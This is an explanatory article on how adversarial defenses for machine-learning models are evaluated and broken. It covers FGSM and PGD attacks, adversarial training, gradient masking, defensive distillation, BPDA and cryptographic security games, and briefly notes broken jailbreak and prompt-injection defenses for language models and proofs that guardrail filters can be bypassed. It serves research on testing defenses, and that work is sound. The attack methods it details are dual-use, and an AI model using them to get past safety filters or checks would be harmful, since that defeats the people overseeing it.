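# Evaluating adversarial defenses, and why so many published defenses were broken

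## What an adversarial defense claims and what a test can show

An adversarial defense is a method for keeping a machine-learning model correct, or safe, when someone picks its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Work on evading learned classifiers goes back to at least 2004, and the field grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a picture could make neural networks misclassify it. Attackers also try to get malware past detectors and spam past mail filters, but most methods for testing defenses come from image classification, where it is easy to set a numerical limit on the attacker's changes.

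Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that looks like colored noise. GoogLeNet then labeled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern changed each value in the image by at most 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

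Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who may move every value by ε can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so that the small effects add up. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by εmn. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.1 and every value moves by 0.03, the score shifts by about 9. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by less than 0.2, because the changes mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

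### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the model and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is a stand-in for that goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

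A defense's claim depends on how one measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ distance (also called the max norm) is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Each color value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the attacker may then brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, which leaves the digit recognizable.

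The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can use all of it on one value, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly, moving each value by a little over 2 steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without the distance and ε used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Models in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track kept 53.4% accuracy under attack on average, and those in its ℓ2 track kept 76.4%.

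Real attackers are not bound by either distance limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these limits match real threats poorly. They still defend using them, because the limits are precise enough to test against and a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

A claim of robustness must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, possibly a limited number of them, and read outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the winning label. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists every black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

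### From one gradient step to many

The gradient of the loss gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Against a linear model with two classes, no attack within the same ℓ∞ budget can do better than FGSM. For a logistic regression model that classified digits as 3 or 7, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a neural network, the gradient is a reliable guide only near the current input, so one long step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast and should not be expected to find the best available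 change to the input.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget it runs like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
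3. Move every value by a small step, say 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that now lies more than 8/255 from the original, and return to step 2.

A color value of 100, for example, may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105, two upward steps of 2 take it to 107 and then 109, which the attacker cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the picture have by then reversed the sign of the gradient, the next step lowers it to 106. FGSM would have set the value to 92 or 108 in a single step and left it there.

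Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD can stand in for all gradient-based attacks by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss, though isolated inputs of this kind might still exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and their own defended ones, so it does not show that the conjecture holds for a defense that changes how gradients behave.

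### Training on attacks

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. As a formula, the developer wants to

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, so the training can only be as good as the attack used to solve it. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this inner step. On MNIST, their network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a narrow set of examples, and the networks had overfitted to them. Mądry and colleagues therefore trained with PGD, using 7 steps of size 2 and a total budget of 8 on the 255-step scale, and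 then attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 model in several ways.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

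Every row uses the same model and budget, and only the attack differs. A tester who ran only FGSM would have reported a figure ten points higher than one who ran PGD for 20 steps.

The last two rows are transfer attacks. An attacker who cannot access a model's gradients can compute adversarial examples on a substitute model and send them to the target. This often works, even when the two models differ in design and training data, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. It worked poorly against this model, and examples computed on the clean-trained copy had almost no effect.

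Goodfellow and colleagues' defended MNIST network had a 17.9% error rate on FGSM examples computed on the network itself, but a 19.6% error rate on examples transferred from the undefended network. The transfer attack did better even though it used less knowledge of the defended network. A white-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, so 17.9% was not the highest error rate that an attacker with full access could cause.

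### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Two numbers summarize most tests. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, and testers usually count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker then makes it misclassify 45 of those, robust accuracy is 45% and attack success rate is 50%.

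If an attacker finds a δ within the budget that makes the model mislabel x + δ, the defense has failed on that image. Anyone can check this by measuring δ and running the model, and no later experiment can undo the result. If the attacker finds nothing, either no such δ exists or the search missed it, and a failed search is not enough to tell which.

For most networks, nobody can compute the true maximum of the loss in a reasonable time. Testers settle for the highest loss their attack happens to reach, which can fall short of the true maximum but can never exceed it. It follows that

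true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

on the images tested. A better attack can lower the measured figure, and nothing in the test tells us how far. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" for this reason: the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has tried. Sampling at random does not help much. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches for it needs to find it only once.

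The same logic determines how to combine several attacks. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten unaltered images, and we run three attacks on them within the same budget.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy under this attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Transfer from an undefended model | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| Search without gradients | 1, 6 | 80% |

The average of the three accuracies is 70%, and the strongest single attack leaves 60%. Both figures overstate the defense's robustness. An attacker can try all three attacks on every image and keep whichever works, so an image counts as robust only if it survives them all. Images 7, 8, 9 and 10 do, so robust accuracy is 40%. This calculation takes the worst result for each image before averaging over the images. A fourth attack could lower the figure but not raise it. Images 5 and 6 are also a warning sign,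 because weaker attackers broke them and white-box PGD did not. That pattern often indicates gradient masking, where a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker but the model's errors remain.

Combining attacks matters much more for some defenses than for others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on about 50 published models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack left 44.28% accuracy and the four together left 44.04%, so the extra attacks hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues (2020) reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for their defense, but the four attacks left 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% individually, and 18.5% together. The attack that left 79.3% failed to break a single image, since the model's accuracy without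 any attack is also 79.3%.

A certified defense comes with a proof, for a given input, that no permitted change can alter the model's output. One way to get such a proof is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network could take over all permitted inputs, and then check that the correct class still wins in the worst case. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Combined with the upper bound from an attack, it can show quite precisely how robust a model is. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack brought it down to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Few models can be measured this precisely. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the proofs usually require a network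 designed for the purpose, and that the best uncertified defenses often appeared far more robust. The proofs also cover only the particular images that someone has checked.

The leading results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 still come from adversarial training, and they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% under AutoAttack after training on 300 million synthetic images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding a filtering step inside an adversarially trained network. Bunzel found that the MeanSparse model was still the most robust of the 98 models in that track of RobustBench in July 2026. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

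Even a perfect defense might not reach 100% on this test. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the small changes leave an image that no longer fits its original label. Under the formal definition, those images still count as failures.

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that a published upper bound on a defense's robustness can be far above the true value. That year Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a group of defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In 2024 Carlini broke a defense that a leading security conference had just accepted, and said he had broken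 over 30 published defenses in total. In 2025 researchers broke 12 defenses meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

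## Stating the threat model and the attack budget, with cryptography as the example

The designer of a defense has to state what would count as breaking it, using a threat model that specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, as Carlini and colleagues note, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a critic can refute "our classifier is robust to adversarial attacks" by painting over the whole picture, while the designer can dismiss any subtler attack as outside the claim. A better claim would be that an attacker who has the model's parameters and changes each color value by at most 8/255 cannot bring accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set below 60%. One set of test images altered within that limit that brings accuracy down to 59% would refute this claim, and anyone with the model could check the result.

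The goal determines which errors count. The designer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Some models can refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious, so the claim needs a rule for refusals. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, let the defender win if the model refuses an altered input, but count a refusal of an unaltered input as an error. Without the second rule, a model that refused every input would count as perfectly robust.

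### Four kinds of budget

An attacker with unlimited powers could rewrite the model's parameters or swap the picture for another, so every defense has to assume some limits on the attacker. The figures in this table are invented.

| Budget | Vague claim | Claim that a test can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Withstands imperceptible changes | Keeps at least 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each value may change by up to 8/255 |
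| Queries | Resists black-box attacks | An attacker who sees only the winning label and sends at most 1,000 queries per image succeeds on at most 5% of images |
| Computing time | Makes attacks expensive | No attack that uses less than 100 hours per image on a stated type of GPU succeeds on more than 5% of images |
| Attempts | Blocks 99% of attacks | An attacker who may submit 100 inputs toward one forbidden goal reaches it with a probability of at most 5% |

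A tester can also find the smallest change that fools the model on each image and report the average or median size.

"Black-box" describes what the attacker can see, but not how many queries the attacker may make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drew randomly placed lines across handwritten digits and sent the images to Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST model. They needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. A limit of five queries would have protected roughly half of the digits, and a higher limit would have protected fewer.

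A limit on computing time should specify whether it applies to each input or to the whole attack, because an attacker might spend a week finding a pattern that fools the model on most pictures and then reuse it without any further search. A defense that slows the attacker down can also slow the defender. If it makes the model 100 times slower to run, each step of PGD takes about 100 times longer, and so does every ordinary classification.

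Attempts differ from queries because an attempt can succeed or get the attacker caught, while an attacker with a private copy of the model can query it unnoticed. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and one who makes 500 almost certainly will. A low limit on attempts is sometimes realistic. For example, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a forbidden picture.

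### What the attacker may know

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that no harm should follow if the enemy obtained it. Another was that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they liked. Cryptographers now assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

A design is hard to keep secret because every copy of the machine or program contains it, and the people who built it know it. If it leaks, someone has to invent a new one and distribute it to every user, whereas users can replace a leaked key by picking another random number. We can also calculate how much protection a key gives, since 128 random bits have 2¹²⁸ possible values, but nobody can say how many guesses it would take to find a secret design.

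Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial defenses by requiring that any secret be easy to replace and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract it. A defense that draws fresh random numbers for each input meets both conditions, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A defense that adds one fixed secret vector to the model's outputs fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows the output without the vector can subtract it to recover the vector. The same conditions apply to language model defenses that rely on a secret. A trained network's parameters make a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them requires retraining, and adversarial examples computed on the old network will often work on the new one.

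Secrecy can still help in practice. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Attackers did better when their substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute. Against defended models, even the weakest defended substitute did better than undefended ones, by 4.6 points. A company could gain some security by not revealing whether it defends its model, but an attacker who gets two attempts can try one substitute of each kind.

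### The defender sets the limits and the attacker picks the attack

Carlini (2020) writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that "the defender doesn't get to choose the attack that is used." The defender may choose a threat model, even a narrow one, and Carlini would like to see more papers that make modest claims under restricted threat models. He thinks any paper that claims strong results under every threat model is wrong.

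A claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255 limits how much the attacker can change an input, but a claim of robustness to 20-step PGD limits the attacker to one method, and no real attacker has to respect that limit. Gilmer and colleagues describe the difference in terms of who moves first. If the attacker moves first, using a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the attack inputs come from a fixed distribution, and a defender who sees samples from it can train a model to recognize them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and look for inputs that it handles badly. A defender who tests only against a fixed set of attack inputs is in effect assuming that the attacker moves first.

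Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers also have to keep to the stated threat model. If a designer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker has to find adversarial examples within that distance. Examples that exceed it but stay within a small ℓ∞ distance may show that the defense has little practical use, but they do not refute the claim.

### What cryptography offers

Cryptography once had the same trouble as adversarial defenses. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall that early designers argued informally that their algorithms were secure, and people considered an algorithm secure until someone found an attack. Cryptographers then began to define security as a game between a challenger and an attacker.

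A digital signature, for example, is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In the game, the challenger creates both keys and publishes the public one. The attacker may ask for signatures on any messages and must then produce a valid signature on a new message. The scheme is secure if every attacker within a stated computing limit has a negligible chance of winning.

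A claim of security against every attacker must cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can do this with a proof by reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The proof guarantees security only if that problem is hard, and it might turn out to be easy. But many designs depend on the same few problems, which mathematicians have worked on for decades, so doubts about the designs become doubts about those problems.

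Garg and colleagues define a similar game for classifiers:

1. The challenger draws training examples and trains a model.
2. The challenger draws a new test example and gives it to the attacker with its correct label.
3. The attacker may query the model and draw further examples, and then submits an altered version of the test example.
4. The attacker wins if the change is within the budget and the model gives a wrong label without refusing.

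A model is robust in this sense if no attacker with feasible computing time wins noticeably more often than a stated base rate. Because the challenger draws a new example each time, the claim covers inputs that nobody has examined, unlike the proofs behind certified defenses. Anyone who claims an attack can demonstrate it by winning the game.

Villa and colleagues extend the idea to language models and the software agents built on them. Their game has a switch for each of the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model, tampering with its training data or inserting text into what it reads. They measure the attacker's advantage as the probability of a bad result under attack minus the probability of one without an attacker. If a system fails 3% of the time without an attacker and 10% under attack, the advantage is 7 percentage points.

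Cryptography also has enormous safety margins. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a million machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. By comparison, an attack that broke a defense in one day on a GPU performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would use about 2⁶³ operations. Even if each operation tested a key, trying all 128-bit keys would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ days on that GPU.

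The best CIFAR-10 models fall far short of this. Even the MeanSparse model gets about a quarter of the images wrong under AutoAttack, so an attacker with ten random images has a 94% chance that the model fails on at least one. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user, and no known change to an image classifier has a comparable effect.

With margins this large, cryptographers can react to an attack long before it becomes practical. In 2011 researchers found a way to recover a key for 128-bit AES, the standard cipher, in about 2¹²⁶ steps. That is still far out of reach, but the result was notable because it beat trying every key. The US standards institute chose AES in 2000, after cryptographers had spent about two years attacking the fifteen candidates in a public contest. By contrast, usually only the designers of an adversarial defense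 have attacked it before it is published.

### Where the analogy fails

Researchers have not agreed on a hardness assumption for adversarial examples. Computing a network's exact robustness within an ℓp budget (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. This gives a defender little assurance, because the result concerns exact answers for the most difficult networks. An attacker needs only one error in an ordinary network, and PGD often finds one in seconds.

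Errors matter only if someone can find them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness work, that there is always a prompt that gets past an AI system's rules. The proof does not show how to find that prompt. Similarly, every cipher has a correct key, and its users rely on attackers being unable to find it.

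Garg and colleagues proved that a classifier can be secure in the same way. They take any task whose classifier has adversarial examples and attach to each input a short digital signature and the public key for checking it. They store the key in an error-correcting code, so it can be recovered even after many bits have changed. The new classifier checks the signature, refuses the input if the check fails, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature and cannot forge one. Substituting a different public key would take more changes than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature, so adversarial examples do exist within the budget, but finding them takes more computation than any feasible attacker can perform.

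The construction works because whoever produces the inputs also signs them, but images of real stop signs carry no such signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image classification could gain anything similar. They also prove a converse, that a gap of this kind between attackers with feasible and unlimited computation can exist only if some problems are computationally hard in the way cryptography needs.

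Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study how the outcome depends on each side's computing power. The attacker can submit any input, the defender can flag suspicious ones, and one side has roughly the square of the other's computing budget. They prove that at least one of two things exists for every classification task that a model can learn with modest resources. The first is an attack that fools every weaker defender with inputs that look ordinary to that defender. The second is a defense that, against each weaker attacker, either answers the inputs mostly correctly or flags them at an unusual rate. The proof does not establish which of the two exists for a task like CIFAR-10.

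For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing text, Gluch and colleagues constructed a case in which neither exists when the gap is slightly smaller. In that case, a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input can resist attackers who defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. They built these models for the proof and concede that the models' behavior is contrived. Still, anyone making a claim about a filter should state how much computing it uses compared with the model it protects.

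The attacker's budget is also harder to define than in cryptography. A forged signature either passes the check or fails it, but "looks the same to a human" has no exact definition, and ℓp distance is a poor substitute. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most pictures it is a large change in any ℓp distance. Changes of equal ℓ2 size can range from invisible to obvious. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely.

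Finally, the model has to stay useful. A cipher works correctly if decryption returns the original message, which a program can check. Villa and colleagues argue that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose AI system. Their example is an assistant that is asked about the next meeting and replies that it is the one after the current meeting. This answer is correct and harmless but useless. Cryptographers can also choose a function because it is hard to attack, while the designer of a classifier has to work with the labels people give to pictures.

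### Do small-norm budgets describe real attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the literature on defenses against small changes to inputs and found more than fifty papers with nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random input from the data and may alter it within an ℓp budget. Because the papers often justified these rules by appeal to security, Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to obey them. They sorted attackers by what each was free to submit.

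| What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with visible changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that a person would accept as genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
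| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated match will put up with cropping and odd borders. A malware author needs a program that still works, and does not care how closely it resembles an earlier one. An attacker who wants to confuse self-driving cars could more easily knock a stop sign over or put a bag over it than make the subtle changes to it that papers often mention.

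Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attacker would need about 16 unaltered images on average to find an error in the MeanSparse model, and about 200 for the best ordinary classifier.

They then tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel border around it alone. Every digit remained readable, and the model's robustness fell to 0%. Under the rule that critics must stay within the stated threat model, this does not refute Mądry and colleagues' claim, but it shows how little the claim would help against an attacker who only needs the digit to stay legible.

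Carlini and colleagues reply that small-norm budgets make a precise first test. This argument is sound where a real attacker could make the same small changes and others too, as when someone uploads a digital picture. It is weaker for malware, where a small change to a detector's numerical input may not correspond to any working program. Even where the argument holds, the test can show only that a defense fails, not that it would withstand a real attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed the small-norm problem as a toy version of the real one, hoping that solutions would carry over. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best solutions optimized the toy measure directly and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

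Goodfellow co-authored both papers but dissented from part of the 2018 one. His co-authors held that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He replied that for security the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should then depend on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a particular defended model was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. That figure depends on the model's accuracy under a single ten-step attack, so a stronger attack could raise it.

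## Gradient masking: when a defense hides errors instead of removing them

A model can withstand PGD because it makes no errors within the budget, or because its gradients no longer lead the attacker to the errors it makes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, a defender can replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Tiny changes to the input almost never alter the classifier's output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still makes mistakes, and an attacker can find them by computing adversarial examples on a smooth model that imitates it.

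Papernot and colleagues used this idea to build an attack. They sent inputs to a target model, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, ran FGSM on the substitute and sent the results to the target. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that such an attack can evade any defense that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. This conclusion is a little too strong, because transfer attacks can fail when the two models differ too much. Even then, the target still makes the wrong predictions, and a different attack could find them.

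### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The last layers of a typical classifier compute a score for each class, called a logit, and then turn the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

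T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defense works like this:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, for example 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

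Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be smoother and less sensitive to small changes. They tested it with an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for an ordinary network. They took this as evidence of lower sensitivity. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method also stopped FGSM.

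The gradients were actually tiny because the distilled network's logits were so large. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T goes back to 1. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

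Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by a margin m. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class, which equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image is

−1/(1 + eᵐ) × (gradient of m)

With a margin of 110, the first factor has magnitude of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records zero, and the whole product is zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and PGD never moves from its starting point. Some software settings round everything below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ to zero, so a margin of 88 is enough.

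The label depends only on which logit is larger, so dividing both logits by 100 leaves the decision boundary where it was. But it cuts the margin to 1.1, so the first factor is about 0.25 in size and the attacker has a gradient again. Conversely, anyone could make an undefended network look robust to these attacks by multiplying its logits by 100, without removing any errors.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, made two small changes to the original attack, and reached a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they left out the softmax altogether. To reach a target class t, their attack minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times

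max(largest other logit − zₜ, 0)

This term reaches zero when the target class catches up with the others, and its slope doesn't shrink as the margin grows. The attack succeeded on every image tested in both datasets, though distillation made the attacker change the images somewhat more. The average ℓ2 change was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks, compared with 1.76 on ordinary ones, and 0.60 compared with 0.33 on CIFAR-10.

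Rounding may not be the full explanation, because FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not say why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a simple gradient-sign attack aimed at a chosen label could also get past distillation. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and wrote that it destroyed gradients "instead of reducing the model's error". Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails before treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

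### Three forms of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked at defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, as opposed to networks that happen to learn it during training. They found three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense includes a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Rounding each color to a few levels has this effect.
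- **Stochastic gradients** depend on random choices that the defense makes for each input, such as resizing the picture by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may be misleading for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as running a generative model many times to clean up a picture. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step, and a hundred factors of 0.5 give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

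Each form has its own remedy.

### Replacing a missing gradient: BPDA

Suppose a defense applies a function g to the picture before passing it to the classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of g multiplied by the gradient of the classifier's loss at g(x). If g rounds its input, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But the designer wants g to preserve the picture, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

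∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), computed at u = g(x)

For example, suppose g rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth. It rounds 0.52 to 0.5, and changing 0.52 slightly doesn't change the output, so the true slope is zero. If the classifier's loss has a slope of 3 at 0.5, the attacker uses that slope instead and raises the pixel by 0.04, to 0.56. The defense now rounds it to 0.6, and the loss goes up by about 0.3.

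This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In general, the attacker runs the real defense forward and uses the derivative of a smooth substitute only when computing gradients. Running the real defense forward matters because the attacker needs gradients at the values the network receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack either failed or became many times less effective. BPDA is often slower than ordinary PGD because its approximate gradients require more steps.

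Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow, shows how to choose a substitute when g(x) looks nothing like x. It replaces each color value between 0 and 1 with a row of bits. With ten bits, bit k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. The designers wanted to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary gradient attacks cannot run on bits, so the designers created their own attack and used it to train and test the model.

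Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a ramp:

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

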